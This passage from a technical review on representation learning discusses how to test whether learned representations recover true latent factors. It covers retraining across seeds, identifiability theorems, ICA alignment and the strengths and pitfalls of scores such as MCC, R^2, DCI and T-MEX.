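Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the model's distribution of the factors given the observation, and $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's approximation to it. Suppose the true solution has an average log-likelihood of −100 and a gap of 3, while a false one has −101 and a gap of 0.5. The bounds are −103 and −101.5, so perfect optimisation selects the false solution, and neither restarts nor more data would help.

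To detect this, an assessor has to estimate the log-likelihood separately from the bound. Numerical integration is feasible with two or three latent factors. With more, the assessor can draw many samples from $q(z\mid x)$, average the ratios $p(x,z)/q(z\mid x)$, and take the logarithm. This underestimates the log-likelihood on average, but by less as the number of samples grows. In Buchholz and Schölkopf's experiment, a variational autoencoder started at the true solution and moved away from it. Comparing the bound and the likelihood at the start and end of training would help to explain why. If the bound rose while the likelihood fell, the objective caused the move. If both rose, the starting point was not the best fit within the model class.

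## Retraining the model and comparing its representations

Retraining a model from a new random seed is the most direct test of its representation when the true factors are unknown. If the two runs differ by more than the allowed ambiguity, at least one has not recovered the factors. If they agree, both may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way.

### Definitions with a tolerance

Nelson and colleagues define statistical and structural identifiability with an error tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of parameter settings $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss, $f_\theta$ the encoder with those parameters, and $\mathcal H$ the group of transformations to ignore. A model is approximately statistically identifiable if

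$$\text{for all } \theta,\theta' \in \mathcal S \text{ there is an } h\in\mathcal H \text{ with } \|f_\theta - h\circ f_{\theta'}\| \le \varepsilon.$$

It is approximately structurally identifiable if

$$\text{for all } \theta \in \mathcal S \text{ there is an } h\in\mathcal H \text{ with } \|h\circ f_\theta - u\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $u(x)$ is the setting of the latent factors that makes the observation $x$ most likely. The norm is the largest distance over all inputs, apart from a set of probability zero, so a single badly encoded kind of image can violate either condition. Both definitions also suppose unlimited data and exact minimisation. The disagreement between two real runs therefore includes sampling and training error.

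The first definition doesn't mention latent factors at all, so a model can satisfy it even if the data have no such factors.

When $\mathcal H$ contains only rotations, reflections and shifts, any two runs that are each within $\delta$ of the truth are within $2\delta$ of each other. So if the best alignment of two runs leaves a difference of 0.3, at least one of them is 0.15 or more from the truth. Disagreement between runs therefore gives a lower bound on the error, but runs can agree closely and still all be far from the truth.

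### How every run can make the same mistake

A result can be stable and wrong. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. If $y = x^2$ plus noise and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every fit to enough data gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1/6, although the true slope rises from 0 to 2 over that range.

The same can happen to a representation. Take two independent factors with unit variance and the measurements

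$$x_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12(z_1 - z_2).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance. The measurements are already uncorrelated, with variances 2 and 1/2, so PCA returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ on every run. The MCC between runs is 1, but the MCC with the true factors is 0.71, the lowest that any rotation of two such factors can give.

Variational autoencoders have a similar bias. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) explains that the autoencoders' training objective pushes the decoder to behave like PCA around each data point. This separates factors that change the image by different amounts. For example, moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek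 and Martius (2021) slightly altered standard datasets, keeping the factors intact but changing how the images varied. The leading variational methods then failed to separate the factors, while a non-variational method did as well as before. The earlier successes had depended on the factors happening to match the directions of variance.

Duan and colleagues nevertheless used agreement between runs to choose models. Their method assumes that disentangled representations are the same across runs, up to order and sign, and that entangled ones differ. They tested it on 5,400 models (six methods, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets) and found that it performed about as well as selection with true labels. This is good evidence that agreement is useful on such datasets. But the PCA example violates the second assumption, because every run is entangled in the same way. An assessor therefore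 cannot tell from agreement alone whether the representations are disentangled.

### Why retrained encoders should agree

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues gives conditions under which runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift. Split the network into an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$, and suppose that all optimal runs compute the same overall function $g\circ f$. This is plausible for squared-error training, where the best prediction is unique. Suppose also that each decoder is smooth and invertible on its image, that the encodings fill a convex region of diameter $\Delta$, and that for nearby points

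$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z-z'\| \ \le\ \|g(z)-g(z')\| \ \le\ (1+L)\,\|z-z'\|.$$

The number $L$ limits how far the decoder stretches or shrinks distances. With $L=0$ it preserves them exactly. The two encoders then agree up to a rigid transformation with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ depends only on the dimension $D$ of the representation.

The proof uses the map $T = g'^{-1}\circ g$, which converts the first run's encodings into the second's. Each decoder contributes a factor of at most $1+L$, so $T$ changes lengths by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2$. This holds for all pairs of encodings, not only nearby ones, because the region is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of them. No distance therefore changes by more than $(2L+L^2)\Delta$. The square root comes from a 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, which then implies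 that $T$ is close to a map that preserves all distances.

The bound is weak. Nelson and colleagues give a recursive formula for $c_D$, and in three dimensions it is about 18.8.

| $L$ | $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ | Bound in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | $2.7\,\Delta$ |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | $8.6\,\Delta$ |
| 1 | 1.73 | $33\,\Delta$ |

Two sets of diameter $\Delta$ in three dimensions are at most about $1.2\,\Delta$ apart once they are centred on each other. The bound therefore excludes something only if $L$ is below about 0.002. The theorem is more useful for its qualitative prediction that less distortion in the decoder leads to more agreement between runs.

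Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the earlier layers of classifiers and language models, taking the penultimate layer as the output. But *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* identifies that layer only up to a linear map, which can itself stretch distances, so the bound does not follow. Using the centred logits as the output could repair the argument, since the probabilities determine these exactly, but the limit on distortion would then have to cover the final weight matrix too.

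### From a rotation to individual coordinates

Even when a rigid alignment matches two runs, their individual coordinates may differ completely. Nelson and colleagues remove this remaining ambiguity by applying linear ICA to each run's encodings. Whitening reduces any linear ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, and ICA then picks the rotation that maximizes its contrast function. They prove in their second theorem that if the encodings of two runs agree up to a linear map with error $\varepsilon$, the ICA coordinates agree up to order and sign with error $K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$.

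The constants $K$ and $K'$ grow as the peak of the contrast function becomes flatter. With Gaussian encodings the function has no peak, so each run may return different axes. *DSReg* (2026) describes a similar limit for world models trained without reconstruction. With Gaussian factors, earlier theory recovered the latent state only up to a rotation or reflection, and narrowing this ambiguity required an additional structural assumption.

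The second theorem requires a well-defined peak but not independent factors. ICA can therefore give the same axes in every run even when the true factors are dependent, as causally related factors usually are. If the factors are correlated, these axes can't match them exactly, because whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated. For two factors with a correlation of 0.8, the highest MCC that uncorrelated coordinates can reach is about 0.89.

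For structural identifiability, the third theorem adds assumptions about the world:

- The true factors are independent and non-Gaussian.
- The true mixing function is smooth and invertible, and it also distorts distances by only a limited factor.
- The autoencoder reconstructs every observation perfectly, and its model class contains the true solution.

The proof treats the inverse of the true mixing function as if it were the encoder of another run. Buchholz and Schölkopf's isometry theorem is similar but limits the average distortion instead of the distortion at every point. Retraining does not test any of the assumptions about the true factors or the mixing function.

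Some simple images come close to satisfying the distance condition. When a white square moves sideways, each small step changes the same number of pixels, wherever the square is. Changing its size is less regular because, in the calculation by Nelson and colleagues, the stretching is proportional to the square root of the square's width. If the width varies fourfold, the stretching varies twofold. Even with the best choice of units, $1+L$ is then $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ is 1.

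### Experiments on agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues first tested the prediction about distortion on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained pairs of autoencoders that compressed each image to two numbers. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so distortion came only from the activation function, which multiplies negative inputs by a number $\alpha$ and leaves positive ones unchanged. With three decoder layers, the stretching factor is at most $1/\alpha^3$, which equals 1 for $\alpha=1$, 1.37 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 8 for $\alpha=0.5$.

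They trained ten pairs at each of six values of $\alpha$ and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction. Among the other 49, the difference after rigid alignment fell towards zero as the measured distortion fell, roughly along a curve of the predicted shape. Pairs could agree without reconstructing the digits well. At $\alpha=1$ the autoencoder is linear, so it can do no better than project the digits onto a flat plane. Every good run should find the same plane, but few people would call its two coordinates the factors that generate handwriting.

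They then compared existing networks in pairs. The masked autoencoders in the table learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Each entry is the average distance between the two models' encodings of the same input after alignment, divided by the largest distance between any two encodings. The rigid fit includes an overall change of scale.

| Pair | Order and sign only | Rigid | Linear | ICA, then order and sign |
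|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, two versions | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Chest X-ray masked autoencoders, two sizes | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement from the best rigid fit, even though it found its axes without using the pairing of the two models' encodings. This is a success, but most of the disagreement between coordinates remained.

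The other columns are harder to interpret. The theory predicts linear agreement for language models and nearly rigid agreement for masked autoencoders, but the linear fit barely improved on the rigid one for Pythia and cut the error by more than half for both pairs of masked autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues also measured the errors on the data they used to fit the alignments, which favours the linear map because it has the most free parameters. The table also lacks a baseline, so an error of 0.15 could be good or worthless. In a round, high-dimensional cloud, predicting the mean for every input gives an error of about 0.7 on this scale, but a single outlier ten times as far from the centre as the other points lowers that to about 0.1.

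### Experiments on recovering factors

To test structural recovery, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, varying only the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and applied ICA to the encodings. The table shows modularity, which measures how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. They took the specialised methods' scores from an earlier study.

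| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | With ICA | Best of three specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

ICA helped a lot on the three rendered datasets but hardly at all on MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robotic set-up. The paper describes the results as state of the art, but in its appendix tables QLAE, an autoencoder with discrete codes, averaged 0.76 across the four datasets, compared with 0.64 for ICA.

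Their model selection weakens the claim of unsupervised recovery. They trained each setting three times and kept the setting and training step with the highest modularity, a score that requires labels for the true factors. The comparison with the specialised methods is still reasonable, since those models were also selected using labels. But a user without labels could not select models this way and should expect lower scores. If ten settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would beat the average by about 0.15 by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues against selecting models by such scores because anyone who had the labels could have used them in training.

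The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Laboratories process cells in batches on plates, and differences between plates can obscure the effect of a genetic change. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on some plates to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones, then tested them on other plates. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six genes, the score was 0.690 with the original encodings, 0.717 after whitening, 0.733 after whitening and ICA, and 0.703 after whitening and a random rotation.

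The random rotation is a good control. All three whitened versions contain the same information, but the classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes. The ICA axes therefore have some practical value. However, nobody knows the true biological factors, so better prediction does not show that ICA found them. The whitening and ICA steps also used unlabelled images from all plates, including the held-out ones. According to the main text, the classifiers train on 80% of the plates, but according to the appendix, they train on a single plate.

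### A procedure for retraining

1. Hold everything fixed except the seed, including the data, architecture, number of latent dimensions, objective, settings and stopping rule. A seed often controls more than the initial weights. In the language models of van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, it also changed how documents were packed into training sequences. To separate these influences, vary one at a time. The review *Independent component analysis* makes a related distinction between results that depend on the algorithm's random start and results that could have arisen by chance from the data. New seeds on the same data test only the former, so the subsampling test for finite data is still necessary.

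2. Train at least five runs, and ten if possible. If a fifth of all runs end at a different solution, five runs miss it 33% of the time and ten miss it 11% of the time. van der Wal and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes and found two outliers, both at the largest size. Someone who had picked two of those ten at random would have included an outlier 38% of the time. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) gives 5 to 50 models as the usual range for the method of Duan and colleagues. Decide beforehand which runs to exclude, and use only the training objective to do so.

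3. Fit the transformation that the theorem allows and nothing more flexible. For a guarantee up to order and scale, match single coordinates. For a rigid guarantee, fit a rotation, reflection and shift. Fit it on one set of inputs and measure the error on another. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, a linear regression between two unrelated representations explains about 77% of the variance on the inputs used to fit it.

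4. Compare the score with a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores are well above zero for unrelated representations, and more so in wide networks with few inputs. They shuffle the pairing between the two models' encodings many times and recompute the score. With 999 shuffles, a real score above all of them has a p-value of 0.001. An assessor who reports only the best-matching pair of layers must repeat that search in every shuffle, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also does. Beating this baseline shows only that the representations have something in common. Two untrained networks usually do as well, because they receive the same inputs, so include them as a second baseline.

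5. Report each coordinate or direction separately, along with the worst inputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a network to compute an easy and a hard feature of its input. It learned both, but the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in its representation and the hard one for about 5%. If two runs agreed perfectly on a direction with ten times the variance of another and not at all on the other, they would still share 91% of their combined variance.

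Brain researchers have used comparable tests for years. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) presents a significance test for whether an independent component recurs across people or recording sessions. Comparing components across recordings is a stronger test than comparing them across random seeds, because it also varies the data.

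### Reading the result

If the runs disagree, the first step is to compare their losses. A run with a clearly higher loss has probably failed to train, so its disagreement is weak evidence about the others. If the losses are similar and the runs fall into groups whose members agree with each other, the objective probably has several good solutions.

The runs may still agree on something weaker than the theorem guarantees. If a rotation aligns their representations but reordering the coordinates does not, the assessor can study the space as a whole but not its individual coordinates. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that in sparse autoencoders, individual features often vary with the seed but the subspaces containing them recur. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), retrained models of gene-activity data produced similar clusters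 of cells but different distances between them. The paper uses differential geometry to define distances and angles that are identifiable even though the coordinates are not.

Runs whose representations disagree may still contain the same information. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute a nonlinear feature such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on" in several ways, and no linear map converts one into another. In their experiments, the representations of models trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less alike than those of models trained on different tasks.

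When the runs agree, the next step is to look for a shared bias by changing whatever might cause it. One can retrain with another architecture or objective that the theorem also covers or, as Zietlow and colleagues did, apply a mild, invertible transformation to the data that keeps the factors and the theorem's assumptions intact. In the PCA example, multiplying $x_2$ by 2 and then rotating the measurements by 45 degrees gives $\sqrt2\,z_1$ and $\sqrt2\,z_2$. The two directions now have equal variance, so PCA can no longer single out any pair of axes, including the pair it found before. Linear ICA would still return the same factors after the change if they are non-Gaussian.

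## Scoring a representation against known factors

Comparing a representation with the true factors can reveal a mistake that every training run makes, which retraining cannot. The true factors are known in simulations and in a few real datasets. Researchers usually summarise the comparison in one score. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025. MCC was the most common score, in 25 papers, followed by $R^2$ in nine and DCI in two. Each of these scores can be high for a bad representation or low for a good one.

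### What each score measures

MCC pairs each factor with one learned coordinate, or code, and normally uses Pearson correlation to compare them. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, makes MCC suitable for guarantees up to a monotonic function of each factor as well as those up to order and scale. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian factor and the code is $z^3$, the Pearson correlation is 0.77 and the Spearman correlation is 1. The two versions gave almost identical scores in experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues, so the choice matters mainly when the distortion is strong.

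Linear $R^2$ uses all the codes together to predict each factor, so it cannot distinguish separated factors from an invertible linear mixture of them.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A regression model, called a probe, predicts every factor from all the codes, and $R_{ij}$ records how important code $i$ was for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$, and with $d$ factors the disentanglement of code $i$ is

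$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^d P_{ij}\log_d P_{ij}.$$

A code's disentanglement score is 1 if the code matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score $D$ is the average of these scores, weighted by each code's importance. Completeness applies the same idea to the columns, and informativeness is the probe's accuracy. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove that when there are as many codes as factors, all three scores equal 1 and the probe is linear, the codes match the standardised factors up to order and sign. With a suitable nonlinear probe, they match up to an invertible function of each factor. A perfect $D$ alone implies neither result, although papers sometimes report only $D$.

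| Score | Recovery it suits | Assumption about the factors | Assumption about the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson) | Order and scale | Uncorrelated | One code per factor |
| MCC (Spearman) | Order and a monotonic function of each factor | Uncorrelated | One code per factor |
| Linear $R^2$ | Affine | No factor determined by others | Factors are linear functions of the codes |
| DCI disentanglement | One factor per code | No factor determined by others | As many codes as factors |

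### Encoders built by hand

When a trained model gets a low score, the fault may lie in the training or in the score. Joshi and colleagues removed training from the comparison. They sampled factors and computed the codes from them with a formula, so they knew in advance how good each representation was. Most of their experiments used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. They checked whether each score had four properties:

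1. The score depends on the encoder, not on how strongly the true factors correlate.
2. It equals 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that can vary independently, and is lower if the encoder misses one.
3. Extra codes that leave the recovery unchanged also leave the score unchanged.
4. Codes that are pure noise score about 0.

No score had all four. Hand-built encoders prove that a failure is possible but, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show how often trained networks cause it.

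### Correlated factors

Take two factors with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and an encoder that mixes them:

$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = 0.5\,z_1 + z_2.$$

The covariance of $\hat z_1$ with $z_1$ is $1 + 0.5\rho$, and the variance of $\hat z_1$ is $1.25 + \rho$. The second pair gives the same values, so

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}.$$

| $\rho$ | MCC | Linear $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement |
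|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.08 |

The encoder is the same in every row, but MCC rises because $z_2$ increasingly resembles $z_1$, so adding half of $z_2$ to the code hardly lowers the correlation. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, mixed encoders reached an MCC of up to 0.97, and MCC was more inflated when there were more factors.

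The last column uses the weights of an exact linear probe as importances. Since $z_1 = \tfrac43\hat z_1 - \tfrac23\hat z_2$, two thirds of each code's importance is for one factor and one third is for the other, whatever $\rho$ is. $D$ correctly shows that the codes are mixed. But at $\rho = 0$, even codes that correlate with their factors at 0.89 score barely above the minimum, so a low $D$ does not distinguish moderate mixing from a useless representation.

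For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$, which suits an affine guarantee. But if the theorem guarantees recovery of individual factors, an $R^2$ of 1 is no evidence that the encoder separated them. It is more informative to reverse the regression and predict each code from all the true factors. In the example, this gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5 at every $\rho$, which match the mixing exactly.

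Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, dispute the first property and argue that a score should rise as the factors become more dependent. In their example, a code for a fruit's shape also contains some information about its colour, but because banana-shaped fruits are usually yellow, the code still contains little beyond shape. They propose two scores: minimality, the share of a code's information that concerns its factor, and sufficiency, the share of a factor's information that its code contains. They trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and made the factors dependent to varying degrees. Sufficiency continued to predict how well a classifier could read a factor from a single code, while the older scores became much less reliable. Minimality tracked a measure of robustness to interventions.

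Almudévar and Ortega's argument is sound for prediction within one population. For causal work, the first property is the right one, because an intervention that raises $z_2$ by one unit and leaves $z_1$ alone shifts $\hat z_1$ by half a unit, however strongly the factors were correlated before the intervention. Their experiments also rank encoders at one level of dependence at a time, so they do not show that scores are comparable between datasets with different levels. Their estimates require sorting values into bins, which becomes infeasible when a factor or code has many dimensions.

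### Dropped factors and redundant factors

Joshi and colleagues took ten independent factors and built encoders that returned some of them perfectly and omitted the rest. MCC remained at 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because it averaged only over the available pairs. Counting each missing factor as zero and dividing by all ten would give 0.1 in that case. $R^2$ correctly fell in proportion to the number of factors retained.

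Their results for $D$ conflict. In one place they report perfect disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost, and in another a steady decline. Different normalisations may explain this. In their proof that $D$ tends to 1, an unpredictable factor has almost no weight. Eastwood and colleagues rescale the importances to sum to 1 for every factor, predictable or not. If only one code is left, its importance is then 1 for all ten factors, and $D$ is 0. Anyone who reports $D$ should therefore state the normalisation.

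When factors are correlated, a representation can score well even if it misses one of them. If two factors correlate at 0.9 and both codes copy the first, MCC is 0.95 and $R^2$ is about 0.91, although the representation contains nothing about the second factor beyond what the first reveals.

An encoder can sometimes omit a factor without losing information. Joshi and colleagues describe an electric circuit with measurable temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Resistance is a function of temperature, and $V = IR$, so only two of the four can vary independently. An encoder that returns $T$ and $I$ therefore keeps all the information. Ideally, it would score 1, and an encoder that lost $I$ and $V$ would score less.

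$R^2$ and $D$ gave appropriate scores when one factor was a function of a single other factor. With $z_2 = z_1^3$, they stayed near 1 when the encoder omitted $z_2$, because the probe could compute $z_2$ from $z_1$. The probe must be nonlinear to do this, since a straight line explains only 60% of the variance of $z_1^3$ when $z_1$ is Gaussian. But the redundancy lowered $D$ for a perfect encoder that returned both factors, because the probe could use either code to predict either factor.

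When a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does ($V = IR$), the scores penalised representations that omitted it as if they had lost information. Joshi and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of all current metrics, but that is too strong for $R^2$. A probe that can multiply would predict $V$ perfectly from $I$ and $R$. Even a linear probe may do well, depending on the range of the data. Linear regression explains 98% of the variance of $V$ if $I$ and $R$ are independent and uniform between 1 and 2, but none of the variance of the product of two independent factors centred on zero.

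### More codes than factors

Researchers seldom know the number of factors in a real dataset, so they often give the encoder more dimensions than it needs. This can raise MCC because there are more codes to match with each factor. Suppose two independent factors with equal variance span a plane, and each code is the projection onto one direction in that plane. Two perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the axes, give an MCC of 0.71. With eight evenly spaced directions, some code lies within 11.25 degrees of each axis, so MCC is at least 0.98 even if every code still mixes both factors. *CausalVerse* uses an "over-complete MCC" that keeps only the codes that best match the true factors. This avoids penalising surplus dimensions, but it does not correct for the increase in MCC that comes from having more codes to match.

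The opposite error occurs when several codes share one factor. For example, an encoder might represent an angle $z$ by $\sin z$ and $\cos z$, which together determine it. MCC allows only one code per factor, so in Joshi and colleagues' tests it fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. $D$ stayed near 1 for these codes. For linear mixtures, however, $D$ rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the extra codes were just as mixed. This is probably because the probe can rely on the few codes that happen to lie close to a factor.

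$R^2$ did not change when the extra codes were linear, but it fell sharply for some nonlinear ones. Only rescaled copies of the factors left every score unchanged. The problem is smaller at moderate ratios. With 20 factors, 40 codes and 1,600 samples, MCC and $D$ were near 1 for separated codes and lower for linear mixtures.

### Pure noise

If the codes are random numbers, their correlations with the factors are not exactly zero in a finite sample. A chance correlation over $n$ samples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $m$ such correlations is roughly

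$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}.$$

MCC selects large correlations, so noise gets a positive score. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the numbers of codes and factors are each half the number of samples. They conclude that the ratio $m/n$ governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1.

Their own formula does not support that rule, because it contains the logarithm of $m$:

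| Codes $m$ | Samples $n$ | $m/n$ | $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |

The last row is the problem size they warn about, a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples. Its ratio is 82 times their threshold, yet chance contributes only about 0.18. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives a sharper limit for the largest chance correlation, $\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(n-2)}}$, which also gives 0.18 here and depends essentially on $\log m / n$. If $m$ is fixed and $n$ varies, the ratio $m/n$ seems to govern the result only because it changes with $n$.

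The figure of 0.83 is puzzling. The formula's values in Joshi and colleagues' comparison correspond to ten codes, which means 20 samples at this ratio. With 20 Gaussian samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages 0.42, so a one-to-one matching cannot average more than that. The 0.42 already includes the small-sample effects to which they attribute the excess over the formula. A possible explanation is that they computed MCC on the fifth of the data that they held out for the other scores. That would leave four samples, and chance correlations above 0.8 are common with so few.

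$R^2$ stayed near 0 for noise because Joshi and colleagues measured it on held-out data. The ratio $m/n$ matters for regression because, with 4,096 codes and 500 samples, an unpenalised linear probe fits any factor perfectly on its training data.

### Treating the representation as a measurement

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat each code as a measurement. A theorem or an intended use specifies which factors each code should and should not respond to. For every code $\hat z_j$ and factor $z_i$, they test whether the two are independent given all the other factors. If the test rejects independence, they count the code as responding to that factor. Their score, T-MEX, is the number of code–factor pairs whose test result differs from the specification, so 0 is best.

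This approach avoids the problem with correlated factors. In the two-code example, $\hat z_1$ still varies with $z_2$ when $z_1$ is fixed, and $\hat z_2$ with $z_1$ when $z_2$ is fixed. With enough data T-MEX is therefore 2 for any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1. (Yao and colleagues write that MCC would be 1 for such mixtures, but by the formula above it only approaches 1 as the correlation becomes extreme.)

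They tested the score on a simulated problem of estimating how strongly one observed variable affects another when a latent factor $z_1$ influences both. Adjusting for $z_1$ requires a code that is an invertible function of $z_1$ alone, and any such function works. They compared a fully trained encoder, one stopped after 51 training steps, and a corrupted version of the fully trained encoder with $0.2z_2 - 0.1z_3$ added to its output. Each result is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples.

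| Encoder | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The error in the estimated effect rose with T-MEX, but $R^2$ did not indicate how large the error was. Because the factors are correlated, the corrupted code predicted $z_1$ well, and even the good code predicted $z_2$ and $z_3$ well.

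The second test used 44 videos of ants, three per video, from a randomised trial of a chemical exposure. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. They then tested whether a classifier's output still depended on the exposure once the true behaviour was known. Classifiers that passed gave less biased estimates of the effect of exposure on grooming, with a p-value of 0.0047. That p-value probably overstates the evidence because the classifiers are not independent observations. They shared the same videos and image features, and many differed only in their random seed.

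T-MEX has several limits:

- It counts unwanted responses but does not measure their size. With enough data, $z_1 + 0.01z_2$ fails just as $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ does.
- A perfect representation need not score 0. With ten factors, ten codes, a 5% significance level and tests that detect 90% of real responses, its expected score can be as high as 5.5. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.
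- No valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence between continuous variables. The test they use looks only for changes in a conditional mean.
- It breaks down when laws connect the factors. If the factors are $I$, $R$ and $V = IR$, any two fix the third, so no code can vary with one factor while the others stay constant. Apart from false alarms, perfect codes and pure noise then both score 3.

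Yao and colleagues also warn against judging a representation by the causal graph recovered from it. They simulated 100 systems with three factors and almost no noise, and mixed the first two factors in one of the codes. A standard algorithm still found the correct graph from the codes for 77 of the systems.

### A scoring protocol

1. Match the score to the theorem. Use MCC for recovery of individual factors (the Spearman version if the theorem allows a monotonic function of each) and held-out linear $R^2$ for affine recovery. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* follows the same principle, with MCC for its component-wise result and $R^2$ for the weaker, approximate one. Some theorems recover only blocks of factors. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* scores these by how well the learned representation predicts each true block.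 If the theorem assigns a separate part of the representation to each block, predict that part from the true block as well, since the first regression does not reveal whether anything else has leaked in.

2. Describe the factors before scoring. Report their correlations and any laws that connect them. If some factors are functions of others, choose a set that can vary independently, score that set, and list the remaining factors separately. Count every factor in the set that has no matching code as zero.

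3. Compute every score for two baselines with the same factors, samples and number of codes. One baseline consists of random codes. The other multiplies the true factors by random matrices, invertible ones if there are as many codes as factors. If mixed factors already reach an MCC of 0.97, a trained model's 0.98 is no evidence of separation. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show why baselines matter. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On synthetic data, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, versions with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

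4. Use several scores that fail in different ways, and report them for each factor as well as on average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives an example. As more features became active on each input, MCC stayed above 0.55, while the F1 score, which penalises a feature for being active when its true counterpart is absent, had a clear optimum or declined. When the theorem promises individual factors, add the regression of each code on all true factors, which measures the mixing directly.

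5. Keep the number of samples well above the number of codes, mainly for the sake of the regressions. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC usually settled by 100 samples, while $D$ and nonlinear uses of $R^2$ needed about 500. If labelled samples are scarce, choose the MCC matching on one half of the data and compute the correlations on the other half. With 4,096 random codes and 500 samples, this lowers the score for noise from roughly 0.18 to about 0.05.

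## Trying a method on a physical system with known causes

Researchers need the true factors to score a representation, and they usually have them only because they simulated the data. Most simulate from the model their theorem assumes. Such a test can reveal a programming error, a weak optimiser or too small a sample, but not misspecification, because the data satisfy the model's assumptions by construction. If a theorem assumes noise-free mixing and the simulated images contain no noise, a perfect score doesn't show how the method would handle photographs.

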